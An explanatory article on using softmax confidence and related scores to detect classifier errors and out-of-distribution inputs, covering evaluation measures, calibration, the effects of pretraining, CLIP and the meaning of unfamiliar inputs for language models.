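# Uncertainty-based error detection in large pretrained models and language models

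## What are error detection and out-of-distribution detection?

Uncertainty-based error detection uses a machine-learning model's confidence to flag outputs that are probably wrong. A hospital might let an image classifier sort routine scans and send the low-confidence ones to a radiologist. A question-answering service might answer only when its confidence is above some threshold, which is called selective prediction. This works only if wrong outputs tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and large language models (LLMs), which generate text piece by piece. Both compute their probabilities with the same formula.

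### From logits to a confidence score

A neural classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for each input, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest probability. That probability is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), or softmax confidence. For example, if three classes have logits −2, −3 and −3, their exponentials are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.050, so the MSP is 0.135 divided by 0.235, or 0.58. The MSP depends only on the differences between logits. A class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 5 higher is 148 times as probable. Modest changes in the logits can therefore push the MSP close to 1.

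An LLM does the same calculation, with the tokens (words or fragments of words) in its vocabulary as the classes. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) uses the same formula for both cases. The input is now the text so far, and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The model repeats the calculation for every token it generates, so a twenty-token answer comes with twenty sets of probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the sequence probability.

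### Mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a detector for two problems. Error detection means predicting whether a classifier gets a given input right. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. The two are easy to confuse because the same score and threshold can serve for both, but a classifier can get an in-distribution input wrong or an OOD input right.

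A model can be wrong about familiar inputs and right about unfamiliar ones. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier mistook 67 dogs for cats and 66 cats for dogs, its two most common errors, although both animals were among its training classes. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs step by step, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nobody can say at which step the photographs become "out of distribution", and a detector that rejected everything from the first step on would discard many correct answers. Rejecting an unfamiliar input is always correct only if it belongs to a new class, since a classifier for cats and dogs, for example, cannot be right about a frog.

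Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one from the known labels, for two network designs and 27 collections of unfamiliar images. Even when those images showed new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. Results were worse with corrupted images and deliberate attacks.

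The choice of task can also reverse a comparison between detectors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the MSP with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, by the share of unfamiliar images each accepts when its threshold keeps 95% of the familiar ones. Under the usual convention, a detector should accept every familiar test image, including those the classifier gets wrong, and the MSP did 27.5% worse than GradNorm. When only correctly classified images counted as ones to accept, the MSP did 16.6% better. The usual convention penalised the MSP for giving low confidence to misclassified images, even though an error detector should give them low confidence.

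*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also criticizes researchers for justifying a method by the failures it will prevent, then testing it against an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on any particular classifier. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) describes evaluations that still handle familiar and unfamiliar data separately, and calls for joint ones. Papers also differ in which errors they count. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reserves "misclassification detection" for errors on familiar data, whereas Guérin and colleagues count every wrong prediction. The wider definition suits a deployed system better, since an error does the same damage whatever its cause.

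### Measuring how well confidence ranks predictions

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every confidence threshold, the curve plots the share of right predictions above the threshold against the share of wrong ones above it. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1.

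Suppose a classifier gives three right answers, with confidence 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two wrong answers, with confidence 0.95 and 0.60. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. The right answer at 0.99 ranks above both wrong answers, while those at 0.90 and 0.70 rank above only the one at 0.60. Four of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.67.

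Whoever runs a system has to choose one threshold, which determines both its coverage and its selective risk. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) shows this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network was wrong about 29% of the time when it answered every input, and about 6% of the time when it answered only the half it was most confident about. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the risk would have been zero at any coverage up to about 71%.

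The same paper summarizes the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. In the five-answer example, accepting answers from most to least confident gives selective risks of 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. Their average, 0.30, is the AURC. Some of this area is unavoidable, because two of the answers are wrong and full coverage must include them. A ranking that put both errors last would give risks of 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 0.13. The difference, 0.17, is the excess area (e-AURC), which is meant to measure only the part of the AURC caused by poor ranking.

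*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking, and that e-AURC has the same flaw and still varies with the classifier's accuracy. In the example, moving the error at 0.95 up one place, to the very top, would add 1 to the sum of the five risks, while moving the error at 0.60 up one place would add only 1/4. The paper proposes AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs, so that each place in the ranking counts the same. Switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the order of the 13 confidence scores compared on five of the six datasets.

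Traub and colleagues also point out that AUROC has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how often the classifier is right. This can be an advantage when comparing confidence scores across very different networks. In *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and better AURC than the vision transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But no threshold brought EfficientNet's selective accuracy above 95%, while the transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below one half.

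Much of the disagreement over measures disappears when the models being compared have equal accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two such models, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. If the curves cross, the areas under them can still rank the models differently. The choice of measure matters most when a method changes a model's predictions as well as its confidence in them.

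### Calibration is a different property

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

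$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Galil and colleagues use two imaginary stock-market models to show how calibration differs from ranking. Model A is right 95% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence never varies. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but assigns 0.6 to every right prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. Its ECE is poor, at 0.40, but its AUROC is 1, and an investor who ignored every prediction with confidence below 0.5 would never lose money.

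Rescaling can fix model B's calibration without changing its AUROC. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 reduces the ECE to zero and keeps the answers in the same order. Shifting every confidence by the same amount also leaves a bad order unchanged. The five answers above have a mean confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.60. Subtracting 0.228 from each confidence lowers the mean to 0.60, but the error originally at 0.95 still ranks above two correct answers, so the AUROC is still 0.67.

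In practice, the most common fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended after finding that modern networks were overconfident. It divides all the logits by one number T, which the user fits on held-out labelled data. Temperature scaling always preserves the ranking of inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP) when there are two classes, but it can change the ranking when there are three or more. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) repeats the common claim that the ranking never changes, but Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give a counterexample in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* One input has logits −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. The first has the higher MSP at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but the lower at T = 3 (0.411 against 0.428). Raising the temperature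 increases the probabilities of the other classes relative to the top class. The first input has two classes moderately far behind the top one, while the second has one that was already almost level and had little left to gain.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much such swaps matter. Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps require finely balanced logits, and on CIFAR-100 they found that temperature scaling improved ECE but left selective prediction largely unchanged. Galil and colleagues report that temperature scaling raised AUROC for most of their ImageNet models, though it tended to lower AUROC for models with a temperature above 1. Swaps may be more common on ImageNet because it has more classes. In either case, an improvement in ECE does not show that error detection has improved.

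### The 2016 baseline

Geifman and colleagues trace the use of softmax outputs as confidence to Cordella and colleagues in 1995. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel supplied a common test for it. They trained ordinary classifiers for images and text, divided the predictions on each test set into right and wrong, and measured how well the MSP alone distinguished the two groups. The networks were small by later standards, and most started from random weights.

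| Task | Test error | Mean MSP on wrong predictions | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | 3.7% | 0.71 | 0.96 |
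| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The last two columns show the paper's main lesson, which is that confidence can be badly misleading as a probability of being right and still rank answers well. The digit classifier's average confidence was 86% even when it was wrong, but right answers scored higher still, so the ranking was excellent. On pure random noise, its average confidence was 91%, yet the MSP still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90.

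A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong and recall is the share of all errors that the detector flags. For errors on the digits, this area was 48%, far above the 1.7% that random flagging would achieve. But when errors are this rare, even a detector that ranks predictions well flags many correct ones along with the errors.

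Results varied more for unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes, but only 0.61 for telling newswire from weblogs, which resemble it closely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also built an extra module that learned to reconstruct the input and score how normal it looked. On speech recordings, the module raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.80 to 0.97. They did not show that it also beats the MSP at detecting ordinary mistakes.

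A decade later, Shin and Kim (2026) still call the maximum softmax probability (MSP) the standard failure predictor in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. The MSP can still overstate accuracy while usefully ranking predictions by how likely they are to be correct. In *ShiftGuard*, for example, the classifier's mean MSP was 0.981 on a sample where its accuracy was only 92.4%, yet its error-detection AUROC was about 0.92.

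### Two sources of uncertainty

The main theoretical objection to softmax confidence is that it mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the task itself. For example, a blurred photograph may not show whether an animal is a cat or a dog, and further training will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. According to *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), softmax correctly gives low confidence to familiar but ambiguous inputs, but it can also extrapolate with high confidence into regions without training data. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites a series of similar criticisms, including a 2021 statement by Mukhoti and colleagues that softmax entropy is "inherently inappropriate to capture epistemic uncertainty".

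If the MSP can be near 1 on inputs where the model has learned nothing relevant, no threshold on it will catch the resulting errors. A score for epistemic uncertainty, such as the mutual information among the members of an ensemble, should be high on those inputs and so should detect errors better.

An error detector has to catch errors caused by randomness in the labels as well as errors caused by gaps in the model's learning. Suppose that, for some inputs, two labels are equally likely to be correct. A model that has learned this perfectly gives each label a probability of 0.5 and is wrong half the time. Its epistemic uncertainty is zero, so only its low maximum softmax probability (MSP) indicates that it may be wrong. An epistemic score can outperform the MSP only if gaps in learning cause enough of the errors and the score detects those gaps. For ordinary misclassification, the evidence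 so far favours simple scores like the MSP. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites careful evaluations in which elaborate alternatives rarely outperformed the MSP and other scores computed from the same logits.

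## Does large-scale pretraining make softmax confidence more reliable?

Most of the networks in the 2016 baseline started from random weights and learned only from the dataset for their task. Large classifiers are now usually pretrained on a big general dataset, then fine-tuned with a shorter round of training on the task itself. Pretraining usually makes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, but the gain ranges from nothing to very large, depending on the network, the pretraining method and which inputs count as unfamiliar. The evidence that pretraining helps detect ordinary errors is weaker.

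### Early gains on images and text

He et al. (2018) argued that pretraining on ImageNet only saves time on many tasks, because networks that start from random weights reach the same accuracy if they train for long enough. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, replied that pretraining has benefits that accuracy does not measure. They trained a Wide ResNet from scratch for 100 passes through each task's data. They then pretrained the same network design on a copy of ImageNet with shrunken images and trained it for only 10 passes through CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or 20 through Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes.

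They then used the MSP to separate each dataset's own test images from eight sets of unfamiliar images, including random noise, textures, house numbers and scenes. Here AUROC measures how well the MSP separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, rather than right predictions from wrong ones.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC from scratch | AUROC with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
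| CIFAR-10 | Average of eight sets | 0.915 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.871 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of eight sets | 0.694 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.488 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.755 | 0.753 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Average of eight sets | 0.718 | 0.739 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 0.494 | 0.674 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Other ImageNet classes | 0.727 | 0.717 |

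The averages can mislead because random noise influences them so much. On CIFAR-100, two kinds of noise account for about 86% of the total gain, and without them the average rises only from 0.757 to 0.783. On Tiny ImageNet, scores got worse on four of the eight sets, and the average without Gaussian noise falls slightly, from 0.750 to 0.748. The gain is more convincing on CIFAR-10, where scores improved on all eight sets and by 0.036 to 0.054 on every set of real photographs. The photograph results matter more in practice because a deployed classifier is much more likely to receive an unexpected photograph than pure noise.

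Pretraining also at least halved the calibration error on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, one measure of this error fell from 13.3% to 3.6%, but detection of unfamiliar images, taken from CIFAR-10, did not improve.

The results for text were more striking. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative, then gave them text from five other sources, including newsgroup posts, image captions and translation data. Older classifiers had an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.73. BERT Base, BERT Large and RoBERTa, which are pretrained transformers (networks that relate every part of their input to every other part), reached 0.88 or 0.89. Some of the older classifiers were much worse than guessing. One that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.17 on newsgroup posts, so it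 was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles or computer hardware than about film reviews, which it was trained to classify.

Even the transformers raise many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar text, BERT Large also flags 30.5% of ordinary film reviews on average. RoBERTa flags 43.0%, although its AUROC is slightly higher. The transformers differed from the older classifiers in both design and pretraining, and the comparison includes no transformer trained from random weights, so it cannot separate the two effects.

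### Networks with the same pretraining data can differ widely

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, focused on unfamiliar images that closely resemble familiar ones. They took different networks, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. They then measured how well the MSP separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The two datasets have different classes but similar subjects, such as animals and vehicles.

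| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.812 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.837 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 91.0% | 0.919 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.902 |

ResNets are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. The vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a text transformer processes words. The ViT beat the larger ResNet by 0.08 despite slightly lower accuracy. With the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR-10 was familiar, the gap grew to 0.12. Pretraining on a large dataset is therefore not enough to make the MSP a strong detector.

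The transformer design alone probably doesn't explain the gap over the ResNets, since the MLP-Mixer is not a transformer and did nearly as well. The ResNets also came from a separate project with its own training recipe, which could explain part of the difference.

Labels in the pretraining data mattered too. Fort and colleagues compared a vision transformer pretrained on images without labels to one pretrained with labels, stopping the second model's fine-tuning early so that both were about 89% accurate. MSP had an AUROC of 0.888 for the model pretrained with labels and 0.813 for the other, which did no better than the smaller ResNet.

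The same paper also found a gain on bacterial DNA. The familiar inputs were sequences from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar ones were from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The MSP of a convolutional network had an AUROC of 0.658, while that of a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden letters in DNA sequences reached 0.735. This is a clear improvement, but the detector is still weak, because an unfamiliar sequence would get higher confidence than a familiar one more than a quarter of the time.

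### Does pretraining help with ordinary errors?

These experiments all tested whether the MSP is lower on unfamiliar inputs. For catching mistakes on familiar inputs, the largest body of evidence is Galil and colleagues' study of 523 ImageNet classifiers. To isolate the effect of a training method, they compared pairs of networks that differed only in that method. Distillation improved the AUROC for detecting errors in almost every pair, and its median gain was larger than that of pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

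Distillation trains a network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, its teacher. Students' confidence scores often separated errors from correct predictions well even when their teachers' scores did so much less well, so distillation's success doesn't seem to come simply from copying a teacher's good confidence scores. In one set of cases, the student did better than its teacher despite being a cut-down copy of it. Galil and colleagues do not establish why distillation helps.

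The networks that ranked errors best were all vision transformers, but the amount of pretraining does not explain their lead. ViT-B/32-SAM, the transformer that outdid EfficientNet-V2-XL in selective accuracy, had no pretraining. Plex L's developers pretrained it on 4 billion images, and good uncertainty estimates were one of their aims. Its AUROC was 0.877. The best network in the study reached 0.885 with fewer parameters and pretraining only on ImageNet-21k. Another 17 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k also beat Plex L, including one with just 22 million parameters. Vision transformers from other training recipes did much worse with similar amounts of data. The researchers compared the recipes' settings and found no clear reason for the difference.

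Some pretrained networks can classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to turn images and text into vectors. An image's vector lies close to the vector of a matching description. To classify a photograph, a user supplies the class names. CLIP then computes the similarity between the photograph and each name and divides it by a temperature fixed in pretraining. The results are the logits, which softmax turns into probabilities.

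In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) measured how well the MSP detects CLIP's errors on 13 datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.818, and CLIP's accuracy averaged 62.7%. Results were worst on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use, where CLIP was right 35.8% of the time and the AUROC was only 0.641. A user who rejected the least confident answers on EuroSAT would discard many correct ones and keep many errors. The MSP was generally worse at detecting errors on tasks where CLIP was less accurate, and Lafon and colleagues point out that someone without labelled examples cannot know in advance which tasks those are.

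However, AUROC is only loosely related to accuracy. On a set of aircraft photographs, CLIP was right only 18.1% of the time, half as often as on the satellite images, yet its AUROC was 0.757. AUROC also fell with more candidate answers: when CLIP matched web images to their captions, it was 0.927 with 128 candidate captions and 0.837 with 32,768.

Stronger models did better. On ImageNet, AUROC was 0.808 for the CLIP model used in the main tests, 0.829 for the largest CLIP model tested, and 0.868 for a large version of SigLIP, a related model with a different training objective. The median for the 523 classifiers trained to recognise ImageNet's classes was 0.85. The best zero-shot models can therefore rank their errors about as well as classifiers trained for the task, at least on everyday photographs.

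ViLU is a small extra network that learns from labelled examples which of CLIP's answers are wrong. It raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 0.808 to 0.895, and needed only 2.5% of the available training examples to beat the MSP. But most of its advantage came from training on examples of the task being tested. When trained only on web captions and tested on 12 other datasets, it had an average false-positive rate of 68.6% at a 95% detection rate, compared with 70.5% for the MSP. On the satellite images, where the MSP was weakest, the rates were 85.7% and 87.6%, too high for either method to be much use.

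### Higher accuracy, better features or earlier exposure?

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues called higher accuracy a flawed explanation for the gains from pretraining, even though it is the simplest one, and their results support this. Among the older text classifiers, the one with the highest accuracy on film reviews (87.5%) had the lowest AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text. Among the transformers, RoBERTa was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than BERT Base, but its AUROC was only 0.006 higher.

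An image classifier's accuracy is more closely related to how well it detects unfamiliar classes than to how well it detects its own errors. In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection of these unfamiliar classes was 0.65, where 1 means that both measures rank the networks identically and 0 means that they are unrelated. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. The correlation between accuracy and detection of ordinary errors was 0.03 across 523 classifiers. A plausible reason for the difference is that a better network no longer makes the easy mistakes, so those that remain are harder to tell from correct answers, whereas the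 set of unfamiliar images stays the same.

Better features are a more promising explanation. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an input just before its logits, and Fort and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes them depend less on superficial shortcuts. In one test they took the features of a fine-tuned vision transformer and trained a simple linear classifier on them, using the CIFAR-100 training images plus a single image from each CIFAR-10 class. It separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.987, while the network's own MSP reached 0.921. The features evidently held information about unfamiliar images that the MSP did not use, though the linear classifier had the considerable advantage of seeing examples of them. (A distance score computed from the features, which needs no such examples, also beat the MSP.)

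Another explanation is that the "unfamiliar" classes were already in the pretraining data. ImageNet has at least 153 classes related to CIFAR-10's, including many breeds of dog, and ImageNet-21k contains all of them. When Fort and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, every network pretrained with ImageNet-21k's labels had already learned to label dogs and trucks. Such a network might separate a dog from the CIFAR-100 classes because its features already represent dogs, and might do much worse on classes it had never seen. The benefit of labels in pretraining is consistent with this explanation, but labels could also improve features in general.

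The same problem affects the 525-classifier study, whose unknown classes came from ImageNet-21k. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k had probably trained on labelled images of these classes, so the test favoured them. The researchers removed any class that contained, or was part of, one of the 1,000 familiar classes, and sorted the rest into difficulty levels from 0 to 10 by each network's confidence on them. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped most at levels 0 to 3, where unknown classes are easiest to detect. Despite this advantage, it helped less than distillation at most of the harder levels.

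Several results show that seeing similar images in pretraining is not enough. The ResNets in Fort and colleagues' comparison had the same pretraining data as the vision transformer, but the MSP worked much less well on them. In the 2019 experiments, pretraining on ImageNet, which includes CIFAR-10 classes such as dogs and trucks, did not change how well a CIFAR-100 classifier detected CIFAR-10 images.

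CLIP is the clearest case. It was trained on 400 million captioned images, which must have included many cats, ships and trucks. It separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.695 when the CIFAR-100 class names were the only possible answers. Fort and colleagues then added the ten CIFAR-10 names to the list and used the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the confidence score. This raised the AUROC to 0.947 without training CLIP on any new images.

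The jump follows from the softmax formula. Suppose a photograph of a truck has a logit for "pickup truck", which is a CIFAR-100 class, that is 8 higher than each of the other 99 names' logits. The MSP is then e⁸/(e⁸ + 99), or 0.97. Softmax divides all the probability among the names on the list, so the nearest name can get nearly all of it even when it is wrong. Adding "truck" to the list, with a logit 1 higher than that of "pickup truck", lowers the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names to 0.28. A pretrained model can therefore recognize a truck and still give "pickup truck" a high MSP when "truck" is not on the list.

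Earlier exposure to the unfamiliar test classes isn't always necessary either. In the DNA test, the pretraining data consisted of sequences from the 10 familiar classes and the validation set, which included 60 unfamiliar classes different from the 60 in the final test. Detection still improved, although exposure to related bacteria may have helped.

A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical networks, one with the unknown classes and one without. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a similar comparison for resistance to deliberate attacks. Removing the 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data lowered accuracy under attack by about one percentage point. They did not run the same comparison for OOD detection. The closest they came was their Tiny ImageNet experiment, for which they removed that dataset's 200 classes from the pretraining data. When the unknown images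 came from ImageNet classes that were also missing from pretraining, the AUROC was slightly lower with pretraining (0.717) than without it (0.727). This result covers only one dataset and one type of network, but it is a reason to discount gains from tests where nobody has checked whether the unknown classes were in the pretraining data.

The choice of unknown classes affects results in other ways too. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) divided classes into familiar and unfamiliar by how similar they were in meaning to the training classes, and found that the measured performance of detectors depended on where they made the division. Some classes are also hard for anyone to tell apart. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look almost the same, and all 525 ImageNet classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.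 In the CIFAR test, one of the "unfamiliar" cats is actually a fox. Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.96 when they tried that task themselves, so the labels may be part of the reason a detector scores below 1 on it.

### What is unfamiliar to an LLM?

Researchers can call newsgroup posts out-of-distribution for a BERT classifier fine-tuned on film reviews because they are not film reviews, even if BERT saw similar posts in pretraining. An LLM that answers questions on any subject has no such narrow reference dataset. The only candidate is its whole training corpus, which is not public for most leading models.

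Access to the training corpus would not settle which questions are unfamiliar to the model. Almost every question longer than a few words, however trivial, is unfamiliar if that means its exact text is missing from the corpus, but hardly any are if it means the subject is missing. A question about an event after the end of training is more plausibly unfamiliar, but its words, its grammar and most of the people and places in it may still be familiar. The model can then give a fluent, confident answer based on outdated information.

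Familiarity is also a weaker sign of correctness for an LLM than for a classifier. An LLM may get a familiar question wrong because its corpus mentions the fact once, among many similar facts, or repeats a popular mistake thousands of times. It can also get an unfamiliar question right, for example by adding two numbers that never appeared together in its training data. Even a perfect OOD detector, however OOD is defined, would therefore pass many wrong answers and reject many right ones, as Guérin and colleagues found with images.

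OOD detection still has a clear meaning when an LLM has a limited job. A bank can decide that its assistant should answer only questions about accounts and cards, then test whether a detector catches the rest. The bank's rules define what counts as "unfamiliar", so a question about cooking is out of scope even if the model could answer it correctly. For open-ended question answering, error detection is easier to test than OOD detection because it only requires checking whether each answer is right.

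## Which errors does softmax confidence miss in a pretrained classifier?

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.99, and that methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. If softmax could not express epistemic uncertainty at all, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would do no better than guessing on this task. The claim that it cannot is so common that *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* reproduces 17 statements of it.

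The 2026 paper illustrates the objection with two CIFAR-100 images. A network classified one correctly with an MSP of 1.0. It misclassified the other with an MSP of 0.998, even though it ranked the true class 27th. The paper argues for a score called energy, the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials (the usual sign is reversed here, so that higher means more confident). The energy was 32.5 for the correctly classified image and 14.1 for the misclassified one. However, an error detector only has to score the misclassified image lower, and the MSP did that too.

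*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with methods from several research fields on ordinary images, corrupted images and images of new classes, and the MSP did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no alternative consistently beat the MSP across medical datasets.

### Why softmax often works on unfamiliar inputs

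The usual argument against softmax starts from a simple classifier with two input features, whose confidence keeps rising as an input moves away from the boundary between classes, even far from any training data. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that for a common type of network, multiplying an input by a large enough number can push confidence arbitrarily high. Pearce and colleagues reply that real images have a limited range of pixel values, so a classifier won't receive images scaled this way.

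They also argue that deep networks behave differently from the two-feature example. A network's last layer has one weight vector per class, and each logit depends on the length of the image's feature vector and how well it lines up with that class's weights. The network learns to extract features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually has fewer of these features, which shortens the feature vector and shrinks the logits, much like raising the temperature. The image may also combine the features in an unusual way, so that the vector lines up poorly with every class.

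This second effect lowers confidence reliably only if the weight vectors point in well-separated directions. Pearce and colleagues tested this by fixing the last layer's weights in different arrangements and training the rest of a small network on three handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every case, but the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing was high only when the weights were evenly spread or learned by the network.

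They then examined why softmax still fails on some unfamiliar images. For a ResNet trained from scratch, softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 0.884, and a score that measured how common an image's features were in training reached 0.926. They attributed the remaining gap of 0.074 to a perfect AUROC of 1 mainly to overlap, where an unfamiliar image and a training image have nearly the same features. No score computed from those features can separate such images. A pretrained and fine-tuned EfficientNet had almost no overlap, but it was tested on different datasets, such as flowers and satellite images, which are easy to tell apart.

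### Why OOD detectors often do worse on ordinary errors

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed using the largest logit as the confidence score. They argued that when a dataset has many similar classes, softmax splits probability among them, so even familiar images get a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). On Places365, which has 365 scene classes, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.76 to 0.86. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has few similar classes.

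A near-tie between similar classes is a useful warning of an ordinary error. For example, one image might have logits 12, 11.9 and 0, and another 8, 1 and 0. The maximum logit is higher for the first image, even though its top two classes are almost tied. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.52 for the first and 0.999 for the second, so it is a much better guide to which prediction is likely to be right.

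Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ_c of each class's training images and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around those means. For an image with features f(x), the confidence score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class:

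$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(f(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

The inverse covariance makes the distance relative to the features' usual variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a difference of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same difference in the second adds 25.

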